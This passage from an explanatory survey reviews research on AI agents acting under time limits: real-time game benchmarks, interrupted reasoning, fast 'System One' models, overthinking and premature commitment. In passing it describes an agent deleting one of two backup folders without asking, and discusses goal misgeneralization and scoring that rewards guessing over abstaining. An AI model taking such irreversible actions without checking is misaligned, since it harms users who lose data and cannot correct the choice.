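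No single compromise between speed and quality suited both tasks, so Kang and colleagues built FPX, which chooses the model's size and how many of its layers to store in 4 bits instead of 8, starting with the layers that tolerate rounding best. In the best cases, it improved the win rate in *Street Fighter* by 80% and the daily trading yield by 26.52%. The designers of the trading simulation had decided how much each moment of delay would cost.

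Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Wait*, found that a running clock can reverse the ranking of two models. Their benchmark, RealtimeBench, is separate from Tang and colleagues' despite the name. It has 180 tasks in six types of game, including *Mario*, *Snake* and *Tetris*, and gives agents text descriptions instead of pictures. Each command stays in force until the next one arrives. Scores run from 0 to 100 and measure progress towards a target, such as 260 lines in *Tetris*.

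With the games paused, GPT-6.1-sol averaged about 44, compared with 28 for Jev. With the games running, GPT-6.1-sol fell to 1.51 and Jev to 13.51, and none of the 13 models averaged more than 16.62. GPT-6.1-sol took about 19 seconds per response and Jev about half a second.

Even short delays could be fatal. In one game of *Snake*, an agent chose to turn left, which was safe when it observed the board. But the snake moved every 667 milliseconds and the agent took 824 milliseconds to answer, so the snake had moved down one square by the time it turned. Turning left from there took it into a deadly object.

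The only game in which Jev did slightly better with the clock running was one where a bird flaps between pipes. The agent chooses a schedule of flaps, and the bird follows it while the agent computes the next one. Pan and colleagues think this made the game less sensitive to delay, though they didn't test that explanation separately.

### Planning and reacting at the same time

An agent that can run both a slow model and a fast one doesn't have to choose between them. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* with their Real-Time Reasoning Gym, three games that run on a token clock. In *Freeway* the agent crosses lanes of traffic, in *Snake* it collects food that disappears after a while, and in *Overcooked* it prepares soup with a partner. The game advances once every 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. If the agent has no action ready, it keeps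 moving in the same direction, or stands still in *Overcooked*.

Wen and colleagues compared a reactive agent, which answers at every step, with a planning agent, which reasons for as long as it needs and then carries out a series of actions. Their own design, AgileThinker, runs a reactive model in parallel with a planning model that reasons without interruption. Near the end of each step, the reactive model picks an action using the latest game state and the planner's unfinished reasoning. The planner's information may be out of date, but much of its longer-term advice still holds.

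One game of *Snake* shows the benefit of AgileThinker. The reactive agent went for the nearest food and trapped itself three steps later. The planning agent recognised the trap but was still reasoning about an earlier state of the game. AgileThinker used the planner's warning and went for safer food.

Scores range from 0 to 1 and are averaged over the three games. At 8,000 tokens per step, the reactive agent's score fell from 0.89 at the easiest level to 0.15 at the hardest, while AgileThinker's fell from 0.88 to 0.50. At medium difficulty, cutting the time per step from 32,000 tokens to 4,000 lowered the planning agent's score from 0.92 to 0.05 and AgileThinker's from 0.90 to 0.58.

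Performance depends on how the time is divided between the two models. The reactive model couldn't use the planner's advice when it had only 500 tokens, and when it had too many, it finished early and idled while the planner was still producing useful reasoning. The best allowance was about 5,000 tokens in *Freeway* and 2,000 in the other two games, so it needs tuning for each task.

These results come from the language models DeepSeek-V3 and R1. With the newer DeepSeek-V3.2, on the hardest level at 4,000 tokens per step, the reactive agent averaged 0.42 alone and AgileThinker averaged 0.39. In *Snake* with 32,000 tokens per step, the planner did better alone (0.74) than as part of AgileThinker (0.57). AgileThinker is most useful between those extremes, when the planner has some time but not enough to finish. It also requires access to the planner's reasoning as it is generated, which many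 commercial models do not provide.

Wen and colleagues confirmed the advantage in real time: AgileThinker scored 0.88 in *Freeway*, compared with 0.24 for the reactive agent and 0.12 for the planner. But generating 8,000 tokens took so long that the game advanced only once every six minutes. That pace is reasonable for some office work, but the result is little evidence of how the agents would perform when conditions change as fast as they do in traffic.

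### Does training help?

Pan and colleagues improved Jev without changing the model itself. Between games, GPT-6.1-sol studied Jev's failures, tried other moves in paused copies of the game, and wrote short instructions for Jev to follow next time. One instruction was to release the jump button in *Mario* before jumping again. New instructions replaced the old ones only if they raised Jev's score on a separate set of tasks.

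Jev's average on the test tasks rose from 13.51 to 24.19 after two rounds, with gains in all six games. The practice was essential. One round left the average at 13.08 when GPT-6.1-sol wrote instructions from the failures alone, but raised it to 19.35 when both models also practised. The instructions also helped three other models, although one of them got worse at two games. All the tests used the same six types of game. The method also needs a world that can be paused and restarted.

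Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, trained the reasoning model itself against a running clock, using three techniques:

- **Real-time practice.** The game advances after a set number of tokens even if the model is still reasoning. The model can therefore learn from the consequences of being late, which never arise in ordinary training.
- **Observing without acting.** An ordinary agent sees the new state only after it has acted. Here, each new state goes into the model's text while it is still reasoning, so it can drop a plan that no longer works.
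- **A clock that speeds up.** Training starts with 1,600 tokens between updates and shortens the interval every 40 training steps. To get down to 50 tokens by the end, each change cuts the interval by about a fifth.

They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model with four billion parameters, on *Frogger* (crossing a road) and *Snake*. Each game had three versions for training and a fourth used only for testing. In *Snake*, the fourth version required eating numbered items in order. The table shows the share of the available reward the model earned in *Snake* as they added the techniques one by one.

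| Training | Familiar versions: 200 tokens | 100 | 50 | New version: 200 tokens | 100 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with the game paused | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| + real-time practice | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| + observing without acting | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| + a clock that speeds up | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

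Real-time practice alone accounts for most of the improvement. Observing without acting helped mainly at 200 tokens per update, and speeding up the clock helped mainly at the faster settings. In the new version at 50 tokens, the two techniques together added only eight points. Schneider and colleagues didn't test a faster clock without the extra observations, so the techniques' separate contributions depend on the order in which they were added.

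The agents also made different types of error in *Frogger*. In the new version, where the frog must cross the road and come back, the conventionally trained agent reasoned for too long at 50 tokens per update, and a car hit it in every run. An agent trained to stop reasoning at a fixed limit was never late, but it made a fatal move in 75.8% of runs. The agent with all three techniques won 69.3% of runs, acted too late in 19.0% and made a fatal move in 11.7%. At 400 tokens per update, the fixed-limit agent did just as well, winning 97.2% of runs compared with 94.6% for the agent with all three techniques.

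Schneider and colleagues also report that their agent beat AgileThinker by a wide margin, but the comparison is little evidence of how AgileThinker performs under the conditions it was designed for. They built AgileThinker on their own small, conventionally trained model and gave it 50 to 400 tokens per update, one-eightieth of what Wen and colleagues allowed.

This is good evidence that a model can learn to manage its time when training penalizes it for being late. It doesn't show that the skill carries over to other kinds of tasks, because the new versions used the same small grids and the same few moves. A large model might gain less if it already handles time better, or more if it makes better use of observations that arrive while it reasons. Gradually speeding up the clock also requires control over the speed of the world, which is possible in a simulator but not on a real road.

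### Would faster hardware solve the problem?

As computers get faster, agents might eventually respond quickly enough without special training. Tang and colleagues' token clock can test this, because raising the number of tokens per simulated second has the same effect as running the same model on faster hardware. The table gives success rates at low effort, with the wall-clock figures averaged over three runs.

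| Model | Wall clock | 32 tokens per second | 64 | 128 | Paused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-2 | 15% | 8% | 22% | 18% | 16% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 13% | 4% | 2% | 18% | 22% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18% | 26% | 34% | 32% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15% | 30% | 44% | 56% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27% | 56% | 54% | 58% | 60% |
| Kimi K3 | 13% | 22% | 24% | 58% | 60% |
| Average | 17% | 24% | 30% | 40% | 44% |

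Faster hardware would help. At 128 tokens per second, the average score is only four points below the score with unlimited time. The wall-clock average is lower than even the average at 32 tokens per second, which suggests that slow networks and servers cause a large part of today's losses. The first two models in the table were built for fast conversation, and they lose their advantage when every model runs at the same speed. At 64 tokens per second, the other four all score higher.

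Even with unlimited time, the six models failed 56% of the tasks on average. Faster hardware helps less if the model uses the extra speed to reason for longer. Claude completed 30% of the tasks at high reasoning effort and 64 tokens per second, the same share as at low effort and 32 tokens per second.

The speed an agent needs also depends on the task. In Pan and colleagues' *Snake*, GPT-6.1-sol typically took 14 seconds to respond and would have to be about 21 times faster to answer before the snake's next move. When they doubled the speed of their games, Jev's average fell from 13.5 to 6.6. A car travelling at 20 metres per second would cover about 380 metres in the 19 seconds that GPT-6.1-sol takes on average. Where agents compete, as on Kang and colleagues' simulated exchange, giving everyone faster hardware would still leave the slowest trader in last place.

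Language-model agents that already respond quickly fail mostly for reasons other than delay. *StreamDecisionBench* (2026), which tests decisions on streams of text that keep changing, compares each model with an ideal decision-maker that has the same delays. Three slower models scored close to their ideals, so only faster answers could improve their results much. Jev, a faster model, scored higher than all three but far below its own ideal, because many of its quick decisions were wrong.

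Tang and colleagues' failure labels support the same conclusion. In the three models without adjustable effort, which include Jev, too much deliberation accounted for only 0.7% of failures. Acting when they should have waited, or the reverse, accounted for 26.1%, about twice the share in the other models at low effort.

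## What happens when reasoning is cut short or skipped?

An agent that runs out of time to reason can act on its partial reasoning, or its designers can use a model that picks an action without writing out any reasoning. Both approaches save time but cause different errors.

### Interrupting a model

In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of interrupting a model's reasoning. They first recorded the model's reasoning as it solved each problem without interruption. They then cut the recording at a set point between 10% and 90% of its length, inserted a message and had the model continue from there.

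The message took one of three forms. A hard stop ended the reasoning, so the model had to answer. A stricter version also wrote the start of the answer, such as the box that holds the result of a maths problem. A request to hurry told the model that the user wanted an answer as soon as possible, but let it keep reasoning. An update changed the problem. For example, a model working on a triangle with two sides of 10 units might be told midway that those sides were 8 units long.

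The main tests used Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2, which anyone can download and run. Wu and colleagues repeated the tests with a larger GPT-OSS, Nemotron-3-Nano and two versions of DeepSeek-R1. The problems ranged from school arithmetic to programming and the AIME, a difficult American maths competition. Commercial providers don't let outsiders edit a model's reasoning while it runs, so for GPT-5.4-Mini the researchers could only switch off the built-in reasoning and ask the model to write its reasoning into the answer. The same failures appeared, but this is little evidence of how the built-in reasoning would respond.

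### Reasoning that leaks into the answer

Under a hard stop, accuracy rose almost steadily with the share of reasoning the model had completed. This is close to how an anytime algorithm behaves, and it's encouraging for designers because unfinished reasoning could have been worthless. The main exception was Magistral, which did slightly better on programming problems when stopped late than when not stopped at all.

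However, the models often kept reasoning after the stop. When they were stopped early on a hard problem, their answer was sometimes ten times as long as usual because they continued reasoning in it, which Wu and colleagues call reasoning leakage. On programming problems, even the stricter version had little effect because the models moved their reasoning into code comments. In one program, the model tries one condition after another in a long series of comments and writes "I'm stuck" in one of them.

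Some of the accuracy after an early stop therefore comes from computation that the stop should have prevented. In maths, where the stricter version usually did shorten the answers, accuracy fell. An agent with a real deadline would do worse than the accuracy curve shows, because some of the correct answers would arrive too late. The agent has to finish its answer before the deadline, but tests of reasoning models usually count only the tokens before the answer begins.

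### Panic after a request to hurry

On easy maths problems, asking the model to hurry generally shortened its output with little loss of accuracy. On the AIME and on programming problems, accuracy fell by up to 30%. Wu and colleagues attribute most of this drop to what they call panic, by which they mean that the model ends its reasoning almost at once, not that it feels anything. Their working definition is that the model uses less than 1% of its remaining output space.

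When the request to hurry came 30% of the way through the reasoning, panic accounted for over 90% of the errors that the request added. (Elsewhere the paper attributes up to 80% of the lost performance to panic.) On the AIME, GPT-OSS-20B panicked in 30.5% of runs at that point, but in only 4.6% when 90% of the reasoning was complete. The larger GPT-OSS-120B panicked more often than the 20B version, at 52.8% compared with 30.7%. Magistral avoided panic mostly by not hurrying, since its output hardly changed after the request.

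In one problem, a lottery player picks four numbers out of ten, and the task is to find the probability that she matched all four, given that she matched at least two. GPT-OSS had already worked out that 115 of the 210 possible draws match at least two, and was checking the count when the request arrived. Only one draw matches all four, so the answer is 1/115. The model stopped reasoning and correctly wrote 1/210 divided by 115/210, but gave the result as 1/105.

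Frazier and Yu's best policy requires less evidence as a deadline approaches. A model that panics also acts on less evidence, but it stops reasoning at once, even though the request set no deadline and left room for more.

Terse reasoning doesn't prevent panic either. Wu and colleagues tested Chain of Draft, which has a model reason in short notes instead of full sentences. It raised Qwen3-8B's panic rate on the AIME from 3.8% to 13.1%.

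### Self-doubt after an update

Accuracy fell most, by up to 60%, when new information came late. Wu and colleagues found that the models often treated the update as possibly wrong and went back to the original problem, a failure they call self-doubt. When the update came 30% of the way through the reasoning, self-doubt accounted for about 80% of the errors. GPT-5 classified these errors, and its labels matched the researchers' in 88% of a sample of 50. Self-doubt was more common in maths than in programming, and GPT-OSS showed very little of it.

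In one programming problem, an update that appeared in the middle of the model's reasoning corrected a range of scores from "0 to *y*" to "1 to *y*". The model reread the original statement, which conflicted with the update, and went back and forth between the two. The evidence was somewhat ambiguous, because the update could itself have been a mistake, but the initial instructions had told the model to expect updates and use them.

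Wu and colleagues added a short passage in the model's own voice, stating that it had verified that the update came from the user. This removed the loss on the two easier sets of maths problems and reduced it on the AIME and in programming. They tested only genuine updates, so the result doesn't show that the models had become better at judging them. The same passage might make a false update just as persuasive.

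Training may be a better remedy. None of these models had been trained with updates, but Schneider and colleagues' game-playing model received new states while it reasoned during training and learned to use them. Being able to revise midway is worth the effort because it usually took less computation than starting again. With the added passage, GPT-OSS handled updates to programming problems using no more than 110% of the original computation, and its accuracy was about the same wherever the update came.

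### Models that skip reasoning

A System One model receives a description of the situation and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option after a single pass through its network, without writing any text. The name comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's label for fast, intuitive thinking. Jev, the quickest model in Tang and colleagues' tests, is a System One model.

When such a model chooses badly, there is no written reasoning to examine. It may have misread the situation, for instance by missing that its last action failed, or it may have read it correctly and still chosen the wrong action. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, separated these possibilities with a paired test. Each test state contains a goal, the actions and observations so far, and every action the agent may take next. The model chooses an action and answers factual questions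 about the same state, such as what the agent is carrying or whether the rules permit a certain step. It answers each question without seeing its other answers.

The test has 19,663 states from simulated households and text games, customer service, web browsing, tool use and programming. Li and colleagues ran 17 fast systems on them. Fourteen were System One models, and three were ordinary language models that scored the options with their reasoning switched off. For comparison, they also ran GPT-6.1-sol, which reasons before it answers. The table gives the percentage of states with each outcome for five of the systems. Its last column gives the share of each system's wrong actions for which all its factual answers were correct.

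| System | Facts right, action right | Facts right, action wrong | A fact wrong, action right | A fact wrong, action wrong | Errors with all facts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kev-9B (System One) | 41.6 | 18.4 | 21.0 | 19.0 | 49% |
| Jev (System One) | 66.0 | 17.3 | 10.4 | 6.4 | 73% |
| Eikos-27B (System One) | 69.1 | 15.9 | 10.4 | 4.6 | 78% |
| Gemma-4-31B (reasoning off) | 73.5 | 15.3 | 7.6 | 3.6 | 81% |
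| GPT-6.1-sol (reasoning) | 84.4 | 9.9 | 4.0 | 1.7 | 85% |

For the six most accurate systems, between 73% and 85% of wrong actions followed a correct reading. Good systems read correctly most of the time, so most of their errors would follow a correct reading even if the two were unrelated. Jev got every fact right in 83% of states, so if its errors had fallen at random, 83% of them would have come with all facts right. The actual share was lower, which means Jev erred more often when it misread a fact.

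Misreading the state makes a wrong action more likely. Jev chose wrongly in 21% of the states it read correctly and in 38% of those where it got a fact wrong. For GPT-6.1-sol, the figures were about 10% and 30%. But these systems rarely misread, so perfect reading would still leave most of the wrong actions.

An agent can report a change in the evidence accurately and still fail to act on it. Li and colleagues edited one field in a customer's record so that company policy required a different action. Jev, Gemma and two other strong systems answered every factual question about the edited records correctly, but across 83 matched comparisons they switched to a different action in only 22 to 57% of cases. Eikos-27B switched in 72%.

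### Why do so many systems fail on the same states?

Fourteen of the fast systems (11 of the System One models and the three ordinary language models) chose correctly more than half the time and answered enough of the questions to be compared. On 141 states, all 14 answered every factual question correctly and then chose the wrong action. If each system's errors had fallen at random among comparable states, there would have been no such states. Of all their errors of this type, 56% fell on states where at least seven of the systems failed in the same way, compared with 16% expected by chance.

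These errors are systematic, so asking a second fast system gives less protection than it seems to. However, some of the agreement among the 14 systems may come from shared base models, since seven are Qwen3.8-27B or adaptations of it and two more use Gemma-4-31B.

Strict marking could also produce shared failures, because a good action that the answer key omits is marked wrong for every system that picks it. Li and colleagues checked the simulator results by working out the remaining steps exactly. Between 5% and 42% of the actions marked wrong were as good as any available, depending on the system and the simulator. In the household simulator and one of the two text games, most of the actions marked wrong added at most one step.

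### Letting code combine the facts

When a model answers questions correctly but then acts wrongly, it may have failed to use what it knew, or it may have missed a relevant fact that the questions didn't cover. To rule out the second explanation, Li and colleagues built 1,200 states in which the questions covered every relevant fact. Each state had four ordered rules and a default action, and the model was told to apply the first rule whose condition held. The history established eight facts, four that determined which rule applied and four that suggested plausible actions outside the rules.

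Jev chose the right action every time when it was given only a list of the facts. Its accuracy fell to 79% when it had to work from the history, even though it answered separate questions about the deciding facts almost perfectly. In 125 of its 251 errors, it skipped a rule that applied and followed a later one. In 103 it acted on a fact that was true but irrelevant, and in the remaining 23 it chose the default although a rule applied.

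Jev's own answers to the factual questions were enough to correct most of these errors. When Li and colleagues added the answers to the history and asked again, accuracy rose to 97%. When ordinary code applied the rules to the answers, accuracy reached 99.6%, and the same method brought three other systems to between 96.5% and 100%. The factual questions can run in parallel and Jev takes about 0.2 seconds per state, so this needn't add much time. Gemma, another fast system, chose correctly 99% of the time from the history alone, so a single pass can be enough to combine facts.

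Code can only apply written rules, and most of the other states in the benchmark have none. On 2,783 of those states, adding a system's own answers raised accuracy by only 2.1 to 4.7 points for most of the fast systems. For Jev, adding the answers corrected about a third of the errors it made after reading correctly, but it also made a small percentage of its correct decisions wrong, and there were about five times as many correct decisions as errors of that kind.

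In the household simulator, Jev often lacked a plan. It named the right intermediate goal on its own in only 67% of states. Giving it the next intermediate goal, such as taking an object to the appliance that will heat it, raised its accuracy by 16 points, whereas giving it the relevant facts raised it by 5.

### How much does a slower model help?

GPT-6.1-sol chose correctly in 88.4% of the paired states, compared with 76.3% for Jev and 79.5% for Eikos-27B, the best of the System One models. It typically took 2.3 seconds to answer and cost about 73 times as much per state as Jev. On the 141 states that all 14 fast systems got wrong, it chose correctly 40% of the time.

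It also failed differently. In the constructed states, it was right 93% of the time when working from the history, below Gemma and several System One models. In 60 of its 86 errors, it had at least one deciding fact wrong. Its own answers repeated these misreadings, so feeding them back made almost no difference. Reasoning had largely solved the problem of combining the facts, and most of the remaining errors came from misreading them.

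In customer service, GPT-6.1-sol had the lowest accuracy of the six strongest systems, at 71%. It messaged the customer again in 16.7% of the cases where the answer key called for an action, even though the customer had typically just confirmed that action. Li and colleagues count this as an error because the key comes from successful conversations. Whether it would matter in practice depends on how much harm a wrong action would do and how long the customer is willing to wait.

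None of these tests ran in real time. A car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 46 metres in the time GPT-6.1-sol takes to answer and 4 metres in the time Jev takes. The paired test measures how much accuracy the slower model gains, but not the harm that the extra two seconds could cause.

### Reasoning about questions that have no answer

More time does not help when the deciding fact is missing. In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) removed a necessary number from 582 school maths problems, so that the problems no longer had a single answer. The right response is to point out the gap or ask for the missing number. The table compares the average length of replies to the complete and incomplete problems, and shows how often each model recognised the gap and declined to answer.

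| Model | Tokens, complete problem | Tokens, incomplete problem | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (no separate reasoning) | 212 | 202 | 47% |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 56% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 24% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 17% |

The reasoning models wrote two to four times as much when a premise was missing, and most declined less often than GPT-4o. They often noticed the gap early, then repeatedly returned to the question and tried to guess what the user had meant. Asked only "What is the value of *a*?", DeepSeek-R1 spent several minutes before answering 2. The exception was o1, which shows that a model can reason at length and still recognise that it should stop. These models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

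Such a loop does further harm when an agent is under time pressure, because it uses up time the agent could have spent asking a question. The agent with the two backup folders is in this position.

A quick first guess may help cause the loops. *The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that a reasoning model forms a tentative answer as soon as it reads a question. When its later reasoning conflicts with that answer, it tends to keep rechecking. If that is right, a missing premise would be particularly harmful, because rechecking could never settle the conflict.

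### Does longer reasoning make errors more erratic?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error varies from run to run by giving it the same question, usually at least 30 times. They split the average error in two:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how far individual answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence, the paper's measure of erratic failure, is variance divided by total error.

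On a question with four options, with distance measured by squared differences, a model that always picks the same wrong option has an error of 2. All of that error is bias, so the model's incoherence is 0. A model that picks the right option 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time has a bias² of 0.3² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.12 and a variance of 0.48, so 80% of its error is variance. A fairly accurate model can therefore have high incoherence, because incoherence measures the share of error that is variance, not how often the model is wrong.

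Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, all from 2025, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The more a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Harder questions lead to longer reasoning, so difficulty could explain this pattern. To control for difficulty, the researchers compared runs on the same question, split at the median amount of reasoning. The longer runs were about as accurate, but their errors were considerably more erratic.

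Even so, the extra reasoning may not have caused the scatter. A model that makes a mistake may write more while trying to recover from it. When Hägele and colleagues gave the models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved, and the share of error due to variance fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. An unusually long run is therefore a warning sign, but letting a model reason for longer does not generally make it more erratic.

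Erratic errors are also easier to repair. Averaging several of o4-mini's answers reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers and left the bias unchanged. An agent could generate the answers in parallel to save time, but averaging can't undo a step the agent has already taken.

These findings are compatible with so many systems failing on the same 141 states. Li and colleagues compared different systems on the same state, while Hägele and colleagues compared repeated runs of one model. Every system can get the same state wrong even if the wrong answer changes from run to run.

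More reasoning is most useful when the agent already has the evidence and still has to combine it, as in the lottery problem. It is harder to tell how much it helps. GPT-6.1-sol and Jev differ in training as well as reasoning, so the 12-point gap between them can't be attributed to reasoning alone. Changing a single model's reasoning budget gives a cleaner comparison, although the companies don't publish how their budgets work. Those experiments also didn't count the time the model spent reasoning. In Tang and colleagues' tests, where time passed as the model reasoned, more reasoning effort often did harm.

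## Why do learned agents settle too early on one reading of ambiguous evidence?

Most of the models whose reasoning was cut short or skipped had already been given the evidence. An agent often has to find it, by moving a camera, opening another page or asking the user, and decide when it has enough. Premature commitment means settling on an interpretation or action before gathering or using available evidence that could change it. The agent that deletes one of two backup folders without asking has committed prematurely, but the car that uses all fifteen looks and then brakes for a plastic bag has not, because it had no time to get more evidence.

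Several features of training make this error likely. Researchers found most of them in games and simulated cars before language-model agents were common.

### Situations that look alike

A policy can respond only to differences that the agent can detect. State aliasing occurs when two states produce the same observation. Suppose a delivery robot has to reach the lift in a building with two corridors that look identical to its camera. The lift is on the left in the east corridor and on the right in the west one, and 80% of the training deliveries used the east corridor. If the robot chooses each action from the current image alone, its best fixed rule is to always turn left. This rule fails on the other 20% of deliveries, when the robot is in the west corridor. More training of the same kind won't help, because the robot can't tell the corridors apart from the image.

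The robot could remember which door it came through, or drive on until it sees a room number. It will learn to do so only if it has some form of memory and looking further improved its results during training.

*MNIST-PRO* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) tests language-model agents for this problem. The agent sees a picture of a handwritten digit through a small window that covers about 8% of it. An upright stroke in the window could belong to a 1, a 4, a 7 or a 9. Before naming the digit, the agent can move the window in four directions for as long as it chooses, up to a limit.

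### Learning the sign instead of the cause

An agent trained by imitation learns to predict an expert's actions from recordings of what the expert observed and did. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) showed that such an agent can predict those actions well from cues that did not cause them. In the paper's example, a car has a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The driver brakes because a pedestrian steps out, but in the recordings the light is the easier cue to use.

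Suppose 1,000 recorded frames contain five braking manoeuvres of 20 frames each. A rule that brakes whenever the brake light was on in the previous frame matches the driver in 99% of frames. Its ten errors are the first frame of each manoeuvre, when the driver decides to brake, and the first frame after each manoeuvre ends. On the road, a car following this rule never brakes, because the light comes on only after the car has braked.

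De Haan and colleagues found the same effect when they added the expert's previous action to the screen in Atari games. The imitators played worse even though they had more information. To fix this, the researchers trained a policy that could run on any subset of its inputs, then found the right subset by asking the expert about a few situations or by trying out candidates in the game.

Later work confirmed the effect but disputed the explanation. Codevilla, Santana and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found that simulated cars often failed to start again after stopping. In the recordings, a stationary car almost always stayed stationary in the next frame, so the imitators learned that low speed means no acceleration. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, argued that the underlying problem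 is feedback. An imitator's actions change what it observes next, so a clue that was reliable in the recordings stops being reliable once the imitator is driving. On this view, designers should let the agent practise in a simulator, where its mistakes show up, instead of working out which inputs are causes.

Agents can also learn to rely on misleading clues when they have no expert to copy. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under harder conditions. An image classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them will miss a cow on a beach. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on a platform game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent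 often ran past it to the end.

In every training level, getting the coin and getting to the end earned the same reward. The training evidence was therefore ambiguous, and the agent settled on one reading before it encountered a level where the two goals differed. Moving the coin in a small share of the training levels made the failure rarer, but designers have to notice the ambiguity before they can apply this remedy.

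### Why a policy repeats a wrong guess

Even an agent with good inputs and no misleading clues can get stuck. Suppose an unfamiliar door has a 70% chance of needing a push and a 30% chance of needing a pull. An agent that always takes the likelier action opens 70% of such doors and keeps pushing at the others forever. An agent that remembers its first push failed, and then pulls, opens every door in 1.3 tries on average. An agent with no memory can also open every door by choosing at random. If it pushes with probability 0.6 on each try, it needs about 1.9 tries on average (0.7/0.6 + 0.3/0.4).

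Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) explain in *Why Generalization in RL Is Difficult* why ordinary reinforcement learning produces the first kind of agent. A limited set of training cases is compatible with many versions of the world, and a new case may come from any of them. Even an agent that sees everything in front of it may not know which version it is in. This uncertainty acts like a hidden part of the state, which turns the task into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which observations don't reveal the full state. Ghosh and colleagues call it the epistemic POMDP because the hidden part comes from the agent's limited knowledge of the world.

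In one experiment, an agent guesses which type of clothing a picture shows, and loses a point for every wrong guess until it gets the answer right. By the end of training, the agent knows the training pictures and labels them correctly on the first guess. It has had no reason to learn what to do after a wrong guess, so on new pictures it tends to repeat its mistake. An agent that rules out the labels it has already tried does much better.

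Ghosh and colleagues trained several policies on different subsets of the training levels and combined them, so that the agent varied its actions when the policies disagreed. This improved results on Procgen, a set of video games with randomly generated levels. *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea with an agent that follows its policies when they agree and explores when they don't. After training on 200 levels, it solved 83% of new levels in the maze game, where earlier methods had generalised poorly.

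A language-model agent usually has a record of what it has tried, so it could avoid repetition by ruling out failed options, as the better door-opener does. But training may not have taught it to use the record.

### Scoring rules that reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace many confident errors to the way tests are marked. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 10% sure of an answer then expects 0.1 points from guessing and 0 from abstaining, so it should always guess. If a wrong answer costs *c* points, a model that is right with probability *p* expects

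*p* − (1 − *p*)*c*

points, which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). With a penalty of 1 point, the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of 9 points, only when it is more than 90% sure. Kalai and colleagues propose stating such a threshold in the test instructions, so that a model can adjust to it.

The same argument applies to agents that could look again or ask. Many training environments have nobody to answer questions. There, asking which of two backup folders to delete counts as a failure, while guessing succeeds half the time. Training on this reward would teach the agent to guess. But AI companies rarely publish how they reward abstention, so this explanation remains an inference for any particular model.

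### Stopping with most of the budget unused

Toh and colleagues asked ten models to identify either one hidden digit or two side by side, viewing part of the picture at a time through a window. The models had 36 steps for a single digit and 78 for a pair, enough to cover the whole picture. When they could see the whole picture at once, they named 83 to 99% of single digits correctly. Through the window, the best model, Gemini-3.7-Flash, named 75% of single digits and 47% of pairs correctly. GPT-5.6-Sol used about 6 of its 36 steps and got 37% of single digits right. Five models got no pairs right.

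Toh and colleagues then checked 1,600 runs with pairs of digits. In 323 of them, the agent reported only one digit. It had typically mistaken the blank space beside the first digit for the end of the picture and stopped after about 15 of the 78 steps. In 238 cases it had seen no part of the other digit. This is another case of state aliasing, because the gap between two digits looks the same as the margin after the last one. One or two more moves would often have been enough to tell them apart.

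Stopping early explains only part of the failure. In the runs below, each model worked from its own notes and its latest glimpse. Afterwards, the researchers combined the glimpses from each run into one picture and asked the same model to read it.

| Model | Steps used (of 78) | Share of the strokes seen | Pairs right during the run | Pairs right from the stitched picture | Pairs right from the full picture |
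|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 23 | 43% | 0% | 6% | 82% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 35 | 61% | 6% | 51% | 97% |
| Claude-5-Fable | 36 | 82% | 18% | 69% | 89% |
| Claude-5-Opus | 40 | 81% | 13% | 67% | 91% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 70 | 44% | 0% | 4% | 62% |

GPT-5.6-Sol stopped before it had seen half of the strokes, and stitching couldn't make up for that. The two Claude models had seen about four-fifths of them, which was most of the evidence they needed, but couldn't put it together from their notes. Of 39 runs by Gemini-3.7-Flash that Toh and colleagues examined, 17 carried an early misidentification forward, and 15 of those still had it in the final answer.

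Gemini-3.7-Flash did much better when it could write and run programs. Without being told to, it wrote code to stitch the glimpses together, and it correctly named 88% of single digits and 63% of pairs. It also looked for longer, taking 41 steps for a pair, compared with 28 in an ordinary conversation, though Toh and colleagues point out that the programming environment's built-in instructions may have encouraged the extra effort. GPT-5.6-Terra benefited less from a stitched picture when it received one after every step. It then answered after about 7 steps on single digits and was right 31% of the time, compared with 56% when it first explored for 24 steps using notes and only then got the picture.

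### Buying from the first page

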